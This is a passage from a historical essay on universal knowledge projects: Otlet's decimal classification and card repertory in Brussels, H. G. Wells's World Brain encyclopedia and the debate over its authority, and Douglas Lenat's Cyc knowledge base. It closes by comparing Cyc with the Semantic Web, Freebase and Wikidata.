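- "1851" is in quotation marks, which mark a time.
- (410.11) is another place. The 410 stands for the United Kingdom, and the digits after the point narrow it to London.

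The codes for places have changed since Otlet's day, and his tables used French quotation marks for dates, but the rules for combining codes are his. A colon joins two full subjects. Otlet's own example was 368.42:616.12, which joins health insurance (368.42) and heart disease (616.12). Square brackets group parts of a number and can change its meaning. With 016 for bibliography, 355 for military science and (05) for periodicals, 016:355(05) describes a bibliography of military periodicals, while [016:355](05) describes a bibliography of military science that is itself published as a periodical.

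This grammar lets a short set of tables describe a very large number of subjects, and a person who reads no French can still interpret the card. But the tables kept Dewey's view of the world. One French critic pointed out that the history of North America and of South America each had a division, while all of Europe had only one. Otlet knew the scheme had faults, but people were already using it and any change would make existing cards wrong, so he ruled that nobody could change a number in Dewey's 1894 edition. The physiologist Charles Richet, who from 1896 printed decimal numbers on the articles in his journal *Revue scientifique*, also defended the scheme, arguing that nobody would ever design a classification that pleased everyone and that this one already existed.

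Dewey's American editors felt less bound by the old edition. Otlet spent years pleading with them by letter to keep the two versions consistent. When he examined the current American edition in 1919, he told Dewey he was "grieved and bothered" by how far they had diverged.

### Selling answers by post

The public could consult the cards free in the Office's reading room, which opened for seven hours a day. From 1896 people elsewhere could write in with a question, and staff would find the relevant cards, type copies and post them for a fee. The Office advised correspondents to include a decimal number so that staff would know exactly how broad the question was, and asked for confirmation before sending more than fifty cards.

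The Office received twenty-one requests in the first year. By 1912 it was receiving more than 1,500 a year, or about five each working day, on subjects that included the coagulation of the blood, Bulgarian finances and the boomerang. The staff copied about 10,000 cards to answer them, which would have brought in 500 francs at the usual price of five centimes a card. In 1902 the Office had reported a deficit of more than 22,000 francs, partly because of a printing shop that Otlet had set up.

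Otlet had meant to place complete copies of the Repertory in the great cities of the world, but he had no cheap way to reproduce a card. In 1897 he and La Fontaine offered a prize of 500 francs for a machine that could print fifty or a hundred copies economically, but nothing useful came of it, and staff went on typing each copy. In 1911 the national library in Rio de Janeiro ordered 600,000 cards for 15,000 francs, as much as the Belgian government's grant for 1896. The Office had sent about 350,000 by the end of 1913 and apparently never sent the rest, because many of the sources had gone out of print.

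Some of the smaller customers fared no better. In October 1902 the Scottish sociologist Patrick Geddes, an admirer of the project, asked for a set of cards to guide his students' reading. He had to write again three weeks later, before his next lecture, and although someone replied, the matter lapsed. The people who praised the Office were often visitors rather than users, much as the biologists liked the Worm Community System without using it. Andrew Carnegie, the steel millionaire, wrote in the guest book in 1913 that no visit had ever given him so much pleasure.

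Rayward finds that the Office lacked the money and equipment for the distribution services it advertised with "misguided and misguiding zeal". He also doubts that the copies would have been worth much, since most of the cards came from catalogues that a large library could buy for itself.

### The rival catalogue in London

At the Royal Society's conference in July 1896, Otlet argued for a single joint enterprise based on the decimal classification. He was 27 and not a scientist, and he spoke in French, at length and sometimes out of order. The Society had already decided to write its own classification for the sciences, and the delegates did not change course. The Society's successor project, the *International Catalogue of Scientific Literature*, covers work published from 1901 to 1914 and contains more than a million citations, according to *Source Descriptions*, a guide from Paratext,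 which sells an online index to the catalogue.

The London catalogue had a narrower aim than the Repertory and a sounder way of sharing the work. Each participating country ran a regional bureau that sent in entries for its own scientists' publications, and the Society published them in volumes that any library could shelve. Otlet criticised the catalogue in print in 1899 and 1902, accusing the Society of disregarding established bibliographical rules. In 1905 he proposed that the London catalogue cover the natural sciences and leave the social and technical sciences to Brussels. He got only a general promise of cooperation and a decision to limit the catalogue to the natural sciences. In 1907 the explorer and geophysicist Henryk Arctowski complained that the catalogue neglected Belgian science, and from 1908 Otlet's Office collected entries for the rival catalogue.

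Wikipedia's *International Catalogue of Scientific Literature* records that the Society also could not go on funding its catalogue, and sought help from the scientific offices of the contributing countries. The article attributes the catalogue's end mainly to international tension before the First World War, and to a lesser extent to the fall in the value of currencies afterwards. But the catalogue covered the literature of 1914, so the war itself probably did more damage than the tension before it. A project that depends on subscriptions from rival states is vulnerable when they go to war. The Society's stock went to a London bookseller, who was offering complete unbound sets for £60 in 1935. Mineralogical Record, a magazine for mineral collectors, reports that enemy action in the Second World War destroyed most of what remained.

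A third organisation had followed something like Langlois's advice to specialise. Herbert Haviland Field, an American zoologist, opened the Concilium Bibliographicum in Zurich in 1895 to index zoology and neighbouring subjects. He used the decimal numbers, sold his entries on printed cards, and let subscribers buy only the parts they wanted. He also persuaded Otlet to adopt the standard American card of 75 by 125 millimetres. By 1912 his zoological bibliography alone had supplied more than a quarter of a million entries. The war interrupted its work too. American foundation money helped to revive the Concilium afterwards, but Field died in 1921 and it closed in 1940. Although it had a clear audience and a product people could buy, its subscriptions did not cover its costs.

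### One government's money

The Repertory survived the First World War. Louis Masure, the Office's secretary, kept it open through the German occupation while Otlet lived in France and Switzerland. Masure asked for the subsidy again in January 1919, and the government paid 30,000 francs for that year. It soon raised the grant, eventually to 25,000 francs a quarter, or 100,000 a year. But by the end of 1926 the Belgian franc had fallen to about a seventh of its pre-war exchange value, so the larger grant was worth slightly less in British money than the grant of 1896.

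Otlet and La Fontaine wanted the new League of Nations as a larger patron. In 1919 they offered it the services and collections of the Union of International Associations, a federation of learned and campaigning societies they had founded in 1910. After League officials visited Brussels, Otlet suggested that the League contribute £10,000 towards the Union's publications. Inazo Nitobe, the League official who was friendliest to them, answered that this was "very much larger than I had in mind". He advised them to work through the Belgian government, and warned that the League would still want to deal with other associations directly. The League's immediate contribution was to reprint the Union's list of international associations. When it later wanted an institute for intellectual cooperation, it accepted a French offer to pay for one in Paris.

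The Belgian state seemed generous to Otlet at first. The Prime Minister, Léon Delacroix, promised a park on the edge of Brussels for a "Palais Mondial", or World Palace. Until it was ready, he gave Otlet a wing of the Palais du Cinquantenaire, a large exhibition hall, and the government spent nearly half a million francs on the move. But Delacroix's successors never built the palace, and in 1924 they cleared Otlet's collections out of the wing to make room for a rubber trade fair. He later moved back in, but in 1934 the government closed the rooms for good, and Otlet and his supporters protested outside the locked doors. By then the Repertory held more than 15 million cards.

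After Germany invaded again in 1940, the occupiers wanted the hall for an exhibition of German art. They destroyed tens of tons of periodicals and other papers and moved the rest to a disused university building. Otlet died in December 1944. Most of the cards survived, and a museum opened in Mons in 1998 to house them. It is called the Mundaneum, a name Otlet had used for his collections. Otlet had planned to place copies of the Repertory around the world, which would have protected it as the number of copies protected the *Encyclopédie*. But the only full copy stayed in one building, and the office that owned it paid no rent and had no right to stay there.

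### Lack of money, or lack of readers

Rayward writes in his preface that many of Otlet's wider schemes may have failed mainly because nobody had yet invented the computer, and adds that governments were indifferent. A computer would have solved the copying problem, but it would not have changed what was on the cards. Most of them repeated catalogues that the large libraries already owned.

The catalogue's growth had slowed well before 1914, while the Office still had its subsidy and its rooms, so the war is only part of the explanation. From about 1907 Otlet and La Fontaine turned to congresses, museums and the Union of International Associations, and the bibliographical work suffered. The Office was so often late with its monthly bibliography for an economics journal that it ran up 3,850 francs in penalties between 1910 and 1912. If a richer patron had given them money, they might well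 have spent it on new ventures before the catalogue.

Rivalry with the London catalogue harmed Otlet's project by splitting the scientific work and keeping a major source of new entries from using his decimal classification. Yet the London catalogue stopped before Otlet's did, even though it had the prestige and official delegates he wanted.

After 17 years the service answered only about five letters a day from a stock of nearly nine million cards. Poor service must have depressed demand, as the case of Geddes suggests, so these figures don't show how many people would have used a fast and complete Repertory. But the typical enquirer was a scholar with an occasional question, and a great library could answer many such questions from its own shelves. No large group of people relied on the cards for their daily work, so the government could take the rooms back without inconveniencing many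 voters. Relying on a single subsidy is riskiest for a scheme with so few regular users.

### The part that other people could use

The classification had users of its own. A journal editor could print decimal numbers beside his articles without owning any cards from Brussels, and by the end of the 1890s parts of the tables existed in Spanish, Italian and German. The municipality of Zaandam in the Netherlands applied the Institute's methods to its administrative files. None of these users needed the Repertory to be complete, and none needed the Belgian government. A library that finds an error in its copy of the tables can correct it or leave it, and the rest of the scheme still works.

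It also had a maintainer outside Belgium, Frits Donker Duyvis, a young Dutchman assigned to set up a library at his country's patent office. He wrote to Brussels for advice around 1920 and then visited to see the methods. He found two men working in a barely functioning institute and decided to help them. He continued the work for about forty years. His employer had a practical interest in it because patent examiners must find earlier inventions quickly. The Institute later became the International Federation for Documentation and moved its headquarters to the Netherlands.

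Even the classification nearly became too large for the people who maintained it. Volunteer committees in many countries proposed changes, and full editions in different languages fell years behind one another. In 1992 the Federation transferred the UDC to a consortium of itself and several publishers, who had their own reasons to pay for keeping the tables correct because they sold them. The Federation has since dissolved, but the consortium still maintains the scheme. Since 1993 its editors have kept one master file, from which the editions derive. According to CARNET, the 2011 version has a little over 70,000 classes, while the full printed editions once had around 220,000 subdivisions.

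## H. G. Wells's World Brain and the question of who decides

The English novelist H. G. Wells wanted an institution that would judge whether works were right, which Otlet's office never had to do. Wells, the author of *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*, turned to writing popular surveys of history, biology and economics after the First World War. When scholars criticised these books, he answered, "Damn you, do it better". In November 1936, aged seventy, he asked an audience at the Royal Institution in London to do better by joining the world's other scholars in building a permanent World Encyclopaedia. *Nature* printed the lecture eight days later, according to the University of Illinois Library's *The Idea of a World Encyclopedia* (2016). Over the following year he repeated the plan in *Harper's Magazine*, at a congress in Paris and on a lecture tour of the United States. *World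 Brain* (Wells, 1938) collects these papers under the name he gave the whole organisation.

### What Wells proposed

The organisation would have a permanent office to receive findings from every university, research institute and statistical bureau, then sort, compare and summarise them. A publishing arm would issue a Standard Encyclopaedia of "twenty or thirty or forty volumes" to libraries, schools, newspaper offices and ministries everywhere, and would replace each volume as its contents went out of date. Editors would draw textbooks and shorter reference works from it for homes and classrooms.

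Wells's encyclopedia would contain little new writing. He disliked the articles hurriedly written for earlier encyclopedias, and wanted his editors to select and condense passages that specialists had already written well. Leading authorities in each subject would approve the selections. The work would begin with a list of perhaps ten or twenty thousand of the best books and papers in all fields. Sir Richard Gregory, the editor of *Nature*, thought this list worth making for its own sake.

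The volumes would come with an index to all recorded knowledge and microfilm of the documents. The British Museum was already filming the 4,000 books it held from before 1550, and Wells expected that students anywhere would soon be able to use a projector at home to study an exact copy of any document. Since film is easy to copy, the collection could be kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa at once, so no single war could destroy it.

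### From scattered knowledge to peace

Wells never set out his argument formally, but it has five steps:

1. The knowledge that governments need already exists, in fragments that nobody has put together.
2. People disagree largely because they hold different fragments, or use different words for the same thing.
3. A synthesis that everyone trusts would therefore remove much of the disagreement.
4. People who share a picture of the world will come to share aims.
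5. People who share aims will stop fighting wars.

For the first step Wells relied mainly on two examples. He said the politicians who wrote the peace treaties of 1919 and 1920 used only a very small part of the political and economic wisdom then available. Franklin Roosevelt, taking office during the Depression, asked for expert guidance and found that America's universities had nothing ready for him. The first example is awkward for Wells because his authority for it was the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had attended the Paris peace conference as a British Treasury official and resigned in protest. The politicians had a competent adviser there and overruled him. In Roosevelt's case, economists in 1933 disagreed about the causes of depressions, so an editor would have had no settled answer to compile.

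The second step depends on Wells's guess that people would agree far more than they seem to if it were not for tradition, upbringing and personal obsessions, because human brains are much alike and face the same universe. This is plausible for scholars who argue past one another in different vocabularies. But tradition and upbringing include a person's religion, class and country, which affect what they stand to gain from a given answer. A factory owner and a trade unionist may disagree about the same figures on wages and unemployment because each has a reason to hope for a different result.

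The third step depends largely on trust, which Wells assumed would follow from quality. He expected the encyclopedia to put rival statements side by side and make their authors come to terms, so that it would act as "a clearing house of misunderstandings". That could settle many quarrels among people who think the editors are fair. But Berthier and his fellow Jesuits did not think Diderot was fair, and readers who believe the editors belong to the other side will take their verdict as one more hostile statement.

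The fourth step is the weakest. Two governments can agree on how much coal lies under a border province and what language the miners speak, and that knowledge may make each want the province more. George Orwell made a related objection in his 1941 essay "Wells, Hitler and the World State", summarised by NAB Amplify, a broadcasting-industry website. He pointed out that Germany already had a society whose members thought alike. It also had the planning and state support for science that Wells admired, and was using them for conquest.

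Wells proposed to close the gap between shared facts and a shared aim by having the editors choose the aim beforehand. When people objected that any encyclopedia must be biased, he replied that his would favour a world community. It would oppose "national delusions of grandeur" and present myths as myths, however venerable. Learning the facts would not by itself lead readers to this aim, since a nationalist could accept every fact in the forty volumes and still reject it.

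Wells made stronger claims for the encyclopedia in some places than in others. In *Harper's* he wrote that a common ideology based on it might dissolve human conflict into unity. At the Royal Institution he insisted that it would not by itself solve any of the world's great problems, but that without it any relief would be accidental and brief. This second claim fits better with his other demands, which included international control of the air and a federal world state. But it is still doubtful, because Britain and the United States have kept the peace since 1815 even though their schools have taught different versions of the American Revolution.

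### Who would decide, and who would pay

In his preface, Wells used the term "Competent Receiver" for a body able to direct world affairs. He complained that socialists had planned to take land and factories from their owners long before anyone tried to create a body fit to receive them, and he thought that only a World Brain could produce one. The Marginalian (2022), a literary website, takes the phrase to mean a thoughtful reader, which does not match the preface.

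Wells wanted no dictators and no ruling party or class, and he rejected the government by scientists that some of his friends favoured. He compared twelve specialists with twelve clerks from the morning train into London. In a burning hotel, he argued, the clerks would do as well or better, so specialists have no special fitness to rule. But each specialist would know something the others did not, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, while a hundred clerks would only repeat one another. He concluded that science, rather than scientists, should rule the world.

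Science cannot determine what belongs in an encyclopedia, however. Wells gave that job to a general editorial board, a board for each department of knowledge, and a permanent staff of editors and summarists who would be "very important and distinguished men". He did not explain who would appoint them, how long they would serve or who could remove them. He had rejected professors as rulers, but he put people much like them in charge of an authority strong enough to "control and direct our collective life".

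Wells made room for dissent among scholars. Where experts disagreed, the encyclopedia would print well-chosen arguments from the different sides. Any scholar of standing could become a corresponding associate, criticise the account of his own subject and suggest changes. Wells hoped that new volumes would provoke swarms of pamphlets, and he warned against an improvised "knowledge dictatorship" that overrode the universities. He gave less room to dissenters outside the learned world. Specialists would keep watch "to prevent the corruption of the popular mind", and editors would guard against propaganda. He dismissed most people who feared uniformity as hopeless cases, and asked whether they would also like every clock in a town to keep its own time. Somebody would have to judge whether a critic was a colleague or a propagandist, and Wells provided no way to appeal that judgement.

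Wells admitted that he had not accounted for the starting capital, though he saw no reason why it could not be found. Commercial encyclopedias had cost up to about a million pounds. He expected his own to gather so many of the world's sources that it would be "in effect a world monopoly", with more revenue than any private publisher could earn. Penguin Random House's blurb for a recent edition of *World Brain* describes the encyclopedia as free of copyright, but Wells meant to secure the use of copyrights and raise money from the result. The monopoly would have solved the problem of money but made the problem of authority worse, because readers who distrusted the World Encyclopaedia would have had no comparable work to turn to. Eighteenth-century readers had that choice, since those who disliked Diderot could still buy Chambers.

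Wells worried more about publishers than about governments. He feared that salesmen would rush out cheap imitations or sign up eminent scholars first, and that cults would try to buy the movement. He thought rulers would not grasp the movement's significance because it would not openly oppose them. This is hard to reconcile with his promise to debunk national myths. The French king's council had suppressed the first two volumes of Diderot's Encyclopédie within eight months of the first one's appearance.

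### The Paris congress and after

In August 1937 the League of Nations' Institute for Intellectual Co-operation held a World Congress of Universal Documentation in Paris. "Documentation" meant collecting, indexing and copying documents of every kind. Rayward describes the congress as enormous, attended by official government representatives, and the first on such a scale since Otlet's conferences before the war. Delegates came from forty countries. Wells, one of the English delegates, told them on 20 August that their work was the "rudimentary framework of a world brain". Otlet was there too. *The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia* notes that Rayward could find no evidence of direct contact between the two men, though he thinks it very likely that they at least knew of each other.

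Wells said that the congress had opened his eyes to how much the delegates had already collected. But they were indexers, librarians and microfilm experts, and he also wanted someone to digest the collection. He admitted that this was a considerable and difficult further step, and no organisation took it on. That autumn he told American audiences that the League's committee on intellectual co-operation had achieved little more than "a building, a secretary and a few salaries", and that the mere idea of a World Encyclopaedia would give it heart failure. The committee's Paris institute had organised the congress he had just addressed, and few international bodies had aims closer to his.

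Wells's son Anthony West blamed the technology, writing that his father soon saw that the necessary systems for storage and retrieval did not yet exist. Microfilm certainly had limits. It holds only a picture of a page, so nobody can search its words, and correcting it means photographing the page again. But forty printed volumes did not require better technology. Editors in Rome used ordinary printing to produce the 35 volumes of the *Enciclopedia Italiana* between 1929 and 1937, and its entry on fascism carried Mussolini's signature.

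The larger obstacle was that nobody had the job of building it, whereas Otlet at least had rooms, a staff and a subsidy. Wells asked his listeners to leave him out of it, partly because a journalist had got hold of his private memorandum and announced that Wells would write a whole encyclopedia himself. He proposed a society to campaign for the scheme, but wanted to keep the plan vague for the time being in case a poor early version blocked a better one. He expected the hardest task to be persuading scholars, whom he called preoccupied, impatient and individualistic.

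Events also worked against Wells. In the autumn of 1937 he said that most people overestimated the threat of nationalist aggression. Germany annexed Austria the following March and invaded Poland in 1939. In 1941 an admirer, Reginald Arthur Smith, published a book of suggestions for carrying out the plan, but by then most of the governments that had sent delegates to Paris were dealing with the war.

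### Rayward's charge and the replies

Rayward, the historian who had reconstructed Otlet's career, took a much harsher view of Wells. In *H.G. Wells's Idea of a World Brain* (1999), he argued that the plan belongs to a structure of thought that entails "social repression and control". He thought people absorbed into such a system would lose independence in their own lives for the sake of general betterment, and that the World Brain might become an expression of "totalitarian values and authoritarian control". Shadurski (2020), in *The Singularity and H. G. Wells's Conception of the World Brain*, adds that Rayward expected "doctrinal conformity" and thought dissent and diversity would suffer most.

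Much of the evidence for this comes from Wells's other books. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), clerks keep a card index of the whole world's population, recording arrivals at inns, long journeys and criminal convictions. A voluntary order called the samurai holds nearly all responsible power, including every judgeship and legislative seat. Its members may be men or women of any race, but they must be over 25 and pass an intellectual test. In *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), engineers, aviators and scientists take over the samurai's role. *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) describes a world knowledge system with its central city at Barcelona and 17 million active workers.

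Rayward's charge goes too far as a judgement on the lectures alone, since Wells told the Royal Institution that he did not want an elite in power. But in the same lecture he described a "system of mental control" that would spread around the globe, "directing without tyranny", and in his preface he wrote of a "ruling World Brain". Nothing in his plan guaranteed the absence of tyranny. Shadurski defends Wells by pointing out that he meant the scheme to cross barriers of nation, race, sex and class, and that he counted on administrators with intellect, high morals and no self-interest. That defence has the same weakness, because it gives the public no remedy if the administrators turn out badly.

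Alex Wright's *H. G. Wells's World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker* raises a problem that even perfect administrators would not solve. Wright argues that Wells treated classifying and curating as the calling of an enlightened bureaucracy and never asked who would pay for the work or how much power the workers would have. Wells foresaw the scale of the labour, as the figure of 17 million shows, but his lectures described the staff as distinguished men, whereas Otlet's catalogue had depended on four women with scissors. Wright sees a modern parallel in the people who label data and rate answers for AI companies, whom users seldom notice.

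Joseph Reagle, a historian of Wikipedia, is kinder to Wells in *The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia*. He emphasises that Wells wanted continual revision, openness to correction and protection against propaganda, and he compares this with Wikipedia's neutrality rule. He also doubts that an encyclopedia with its main text only in English, as Wells proposed, could be universal. Bernstein, in *The World Brain*, goes further and likens the plan to Wikipedia "with a sounder institutional basis" and a more elaborate editorial structure. Muddiman (1998), in *The Universal Library as Modern Utopia*, is more cautious about reading Wells's schemes as blueprints for later technology.

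Wells's World Brain closely resembles Wikipedia in its approach to revision and its use of existing sources, but much less in its approach to authority. Wells's contributors needed standing in a subject to propose a change, and a board would then decide whether to accept it, while Wikipedia's founders let anyone edit. Wells never found the people or the money to set up the editorial structure that Bernstein admires.

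## Cyc: writing common sense down as logic

Wells wanted editors to resolve disputes between scholars. More than 250 years earlier, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had hoped to resolve them by calculation. He planned a written language with a sign for every concept and fixed rules for working out what follows from any statement, so that two people who disagreed could say "let us calculate". In 1679 he tried assigning prime numbers to simple concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which he defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6, and the statement that humans are rational is true because 6 is divisible by 3. The method required a complete list of simple concepts, which Leibniz never finished. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, presents the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat as Leibniz's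 direct successor.

### Writing down what encyclopedias leave out

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American companies had formed to compete with Japan's state-backed computing programme. He took the name from "encyclopedia". He wanted to fix a weakness of the expert systems of the time, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow subject but lacked common sense. For decades he told the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles after he reported reddish spots, because it had no rule that cars do not catch diseases.

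*Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an essay based on old papers, interviews and archived web pages, describes the first plan. About twenty people would write the content of 400 encyclopedia articles in a formal language by 1988, and of 30,000 articles by 1993. Within a few years Lenat had reversed this approach. Encyclopedias omit what their readers already know, which is the knowledge a computer lacks, so his staff began writing down what the articles left out. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: people must be awake to eat, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

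To find such rules, the staff, many of them trained in philosophy, read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if a text said that a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet", every reader would know that the head was the horse's. The staff member would note that horses have heads and barns do not, then look for the most general version that was still normally true, such as "animals have heads". By about 1990, each rule took 80 minutes, including testing.

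### One inference, step by step

Cyc has a knowledge base of facts and rules, and an inference engine that derives new statements from them. Staff write the entries in CycL, a language based on formal logic. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives the example (isa DouglasLenat AIResearcher), shown here without some of its punctuation. One general rule is that a thing in one collection also belongs to any larger collection that includes the first. This rule lets the engine move up the ontology, the formal classification on which Cyc is built.

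Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a longer case. With names added, it runs as follows. Ann sees her daughter Beth take her first step. Is Ann smiling? The engine has two facts, daughter(Ann, Beth) and sees(Ann, Beth's first step), and six rules:

1. A person's daughter is one of that person's children.
2. People love their children.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
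4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
6. Happy people smile.

From these it derives:

- child(Ann, Beth), by rule 1
- loves(Ann, Beth), by rule 2
- knows(Ann, Beth took her first step), by rule 3
- accomplishment(Beth's first step), by rule 4
- happy(Ann), by rule 5
- smiles(Ann), by rule 6

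The program actually starts by assuming that Ann is not smiling and applies the rules until it reaches a contradiction, but it uses the same links. Anyone who wants to know why it concluded that Ann is smiling can read the whole chain and see where each rule came from.

Some parents do not love their children, so the chain is a strong argument but not a proof. Lenat's team at first gave each rule a numerical degree of certainty, but dozens of people were making up the numbers, so the team switched to marking almost every rule as true by default. Where two arguments conflict, the engine usually ranks the more specific one higher. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred lives in Vitoria. The engine would conclude that Fred speaks Basque. In fact, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so the conclusion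 would probably be false even though the reasoning was sound. But a user who knew the city could find the faulty rule in the chain, and correcting it once would fix every answer that depended on it.

Speed was a harder problem. Lenat wanted CycL to express anything people say, including statements about what one government hopes another believes, and no general method reasons quickly over a language that rich. Cyc's general theorem prover, which ran only when other programs had failed, was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised programs, such as one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the staff asked a human expert what shortcuts they used, and often wrote another program.

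### Microtheories

With millions of rules, some were bound to contradict others. A rule that people can see each other's noses, for example, fails in a dark room. Lenat therefore placed every assertion in a context, or microtheory, which states its assumptions once for all the assertions inside it. Jedi knights exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the real-world one. Each microtheory has to be consistent, but the knowledge base as a whole does not. Liu gives the example of a Christian microtheory in which Jesus is the son of God and an Islamic one in which God has no son. Both belong to a wider microtheory in which Abraham is a prophet.

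This spared Cyc's staff a choice that Wells's editors would have had to make. It also gave up what Leibniz had wanted, because the engine can calculate what follows within each religion but not which religion is right. The staff still relied on authority for other questions. A former worker quoted by Liu recalls that botanists puzzled over how to express their knowledge in CycL and, when they could not agree, went to Lenat, who would draw some diagrams and settle the question.

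By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran's 2010 usability study, which Liu quotes, found that even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new entry.

### The forecast and the result

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. It reached about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and, by Liu's estimate, 200 million dollars. Rules and assertions are not strictly comparable, since an assertion can be as small as "surgeons are doctors". Lenat's estimate of the labour was fairly good, but he was wrong about what it would achieve.

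He compared the work to priming a pump. Staff would enter knowledge by hand until the program could understand ordinary text, and then it would learn by reading. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might conclude within five years. In 1995, with a million axioms entered, Lenat wrote that the transition was close. In 2001 he predicted that volunteers on the internet would enter ten million assertions the following year and that Cyc would hold 100 million by 2007. In 2016 he declared it more or less done and set about selling it. But according to the 2023 paper, staff were still checking every axiom by hand before adding it.

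Lenat had concluded that a program needs common sense before it can read, so people would have to supply the common sense first. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", for example, "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Turning a newspaper article into CycL meant resolving every such ambiguity, and thirty million assertions were not enough for that. According to Liu, a system the team described in 2006 produced correct translations only about half the time. In 1995 Lenat had also ruled out statistics as a way to resolve such sentences, but language models, which rely on statistics, now resolve them easily.

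Liu does find one sign that the pump was working. Each new assertion cost about five dollars until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. But Liu suspects the later ones were just easier to add, because many were business rules that a customer had already written down.

### Solvent, and little used

Cyc lasted longer than its forecasts because it earned enough money to support itself. At the start of 1995 the project left MCC and became Cycorp, an employee-owned company that stayed free of debt. Liu estimates that about half its money came from American military and intelligence agencies until 2010, and that since 2016 all of it has come from commercial work. For the intelligence agencies it built a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. For the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, it built a system that let researchers query records of heart operations in near-ordinary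 English. These contracts also influenced the direction of the work. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

Liu argues that Cycorp's customers were buying the same kind of database and expert-system services that Oracle or IBM sold, and that common sense gave Cycorp no visible advantage. But Lenat said in 2019 that although the Cleveland system had needed 120,000 new assertions, 95 per cent of the assertions the engine used in answering questions were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc's general knowledge did carry over to a new subject, though nobody outside the company could check the figure.

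Few people outside Cycorp used Cyc. The company released a free subset, OpenCyc, in the early 2000s and withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people were mistaking the subset for the whole. Liu searched for applications of the version meant for the web and found none. Cycorp closed its edition for researchers around 2019 and had by then removed most of its documentation from public view. It never published results on the standard tests that AI researchers use to compare systems. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to logic-based AI, complained in 2015 that an outsider could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved.

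Liu is openly hostile to Lenat's approach, relies in places on forum posts by former employees, and got no reply to questions sent to Cycorp. Because the company was so secretive, the lack of published evidence does not prove that Cyc could do little. But the secrecy explains much of the lack of uptake, since researchers could not compare Cyc with other systems and had no complete copy to build on.

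Like Otlet's office, Cycorp had few users, but its users were paying customers whose money kept Cyc going for four decades. That money did not make Cyc epistemic infrastructure for anyone, and relying on it may even have hindered wider use. A bank or a hospital wanted its own project to work and did not care whether the public could consult the rest of Cyc.

### What its defenders say

Lenat died at the end of August 2023, a month after finishing his paper with Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. They argued that Cyc, unlike those models, can show the grounds for each step of its reasoning. In one project, researchers had statistical links between mutations in patients' DNA and their diseases, most of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain ran from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It implied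 that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the records.

Lenat had made a similar case in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), saying that a program that excels at Go is a long way from one whose conversation should guide decisions about human life. Other parts of the defence are now out of date. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, but then could not say whether he dies in it. Current assistants can answer such questions, so the case for Cyc now rests mostly on its audit trail.

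In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus does not expect Cyc to replace language models, but maintains that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason with it. Wolfram, whose company sells a question-answering system built on curated data, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and says he never managed to use it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc as a goal that persists in the field. The group includes Michael Witbrock, long one of Lenat's senior colleagues, and Denny Vrandečić, who led the creation of Wikidata.

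### Why looser structures spread

Around 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed a Semantic Web. Publishers would add statements that computers could read to their pages, each in three parts, such as "Brussels – capital of – Belgium", and published ontologies would define the terms. Programs could then combine facts from many sites. Anyone could take part, but the plan required millions of publishers to label their pages carefully, with categories that matched other people's, and most of them gained nothing by it. A much smaller scheme, schema.org, caught on. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011 as a plain list of labels for things like recipes, events and products, and sites that used the labels could get more eye-catching entries in search results. One of its designers was R. V. Guha, Lenat's co-author in 1990.

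Freebase, which the company Metaweb opened to the public in 2007, let anyone add facts and create categories without first agreeing on an overall scheme. Google bought Metaweb in 2010, used the data for the fact panels in its search results, and closed Freebase in 2016 after offering the contents to Wikidata.

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that opened in 2012, has statements about more than 100 million things. A volunteer can give a city two populations, each with its source and date, and the database keeps both. If someone enters a second birth date for a person, the software shows a warning but accepts the edit. Wikidata was first used to link articles on the same subject across Wikipedia's languages, so it was useful to many people before it held much other data.

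Strict logic lets an engine infer more from each entry, but it also lets errors spread. In an argument a hundred steps long, one bad rule can spoil conclusions far away from it, so Cycorp needed an expert to approve every addition. Most users of Wikidata look up one statement or a list, and a wrong population figure misleads only those who look at it. Wikidata can therefore accept contributions from people who know a fact but have never studied logic. The drawback is that it holds mostly facts about named things, its classification is full of inconsistencies, and it would be little help in working out whether Ann is smiling.

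Wikidata was open and loose, while Cyc was secretive and strict, so it is hard to say whether openness or looseness mattered more. The mixed cases suggest that both mattered. The Semantic Web was open but demanding, and it spread slowly. OpenCyc was free to download, but its users could not edit the master copy. Freebase was both open and loose, but it still ended when its only owner had no more use for it.

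### Doing without an ontology

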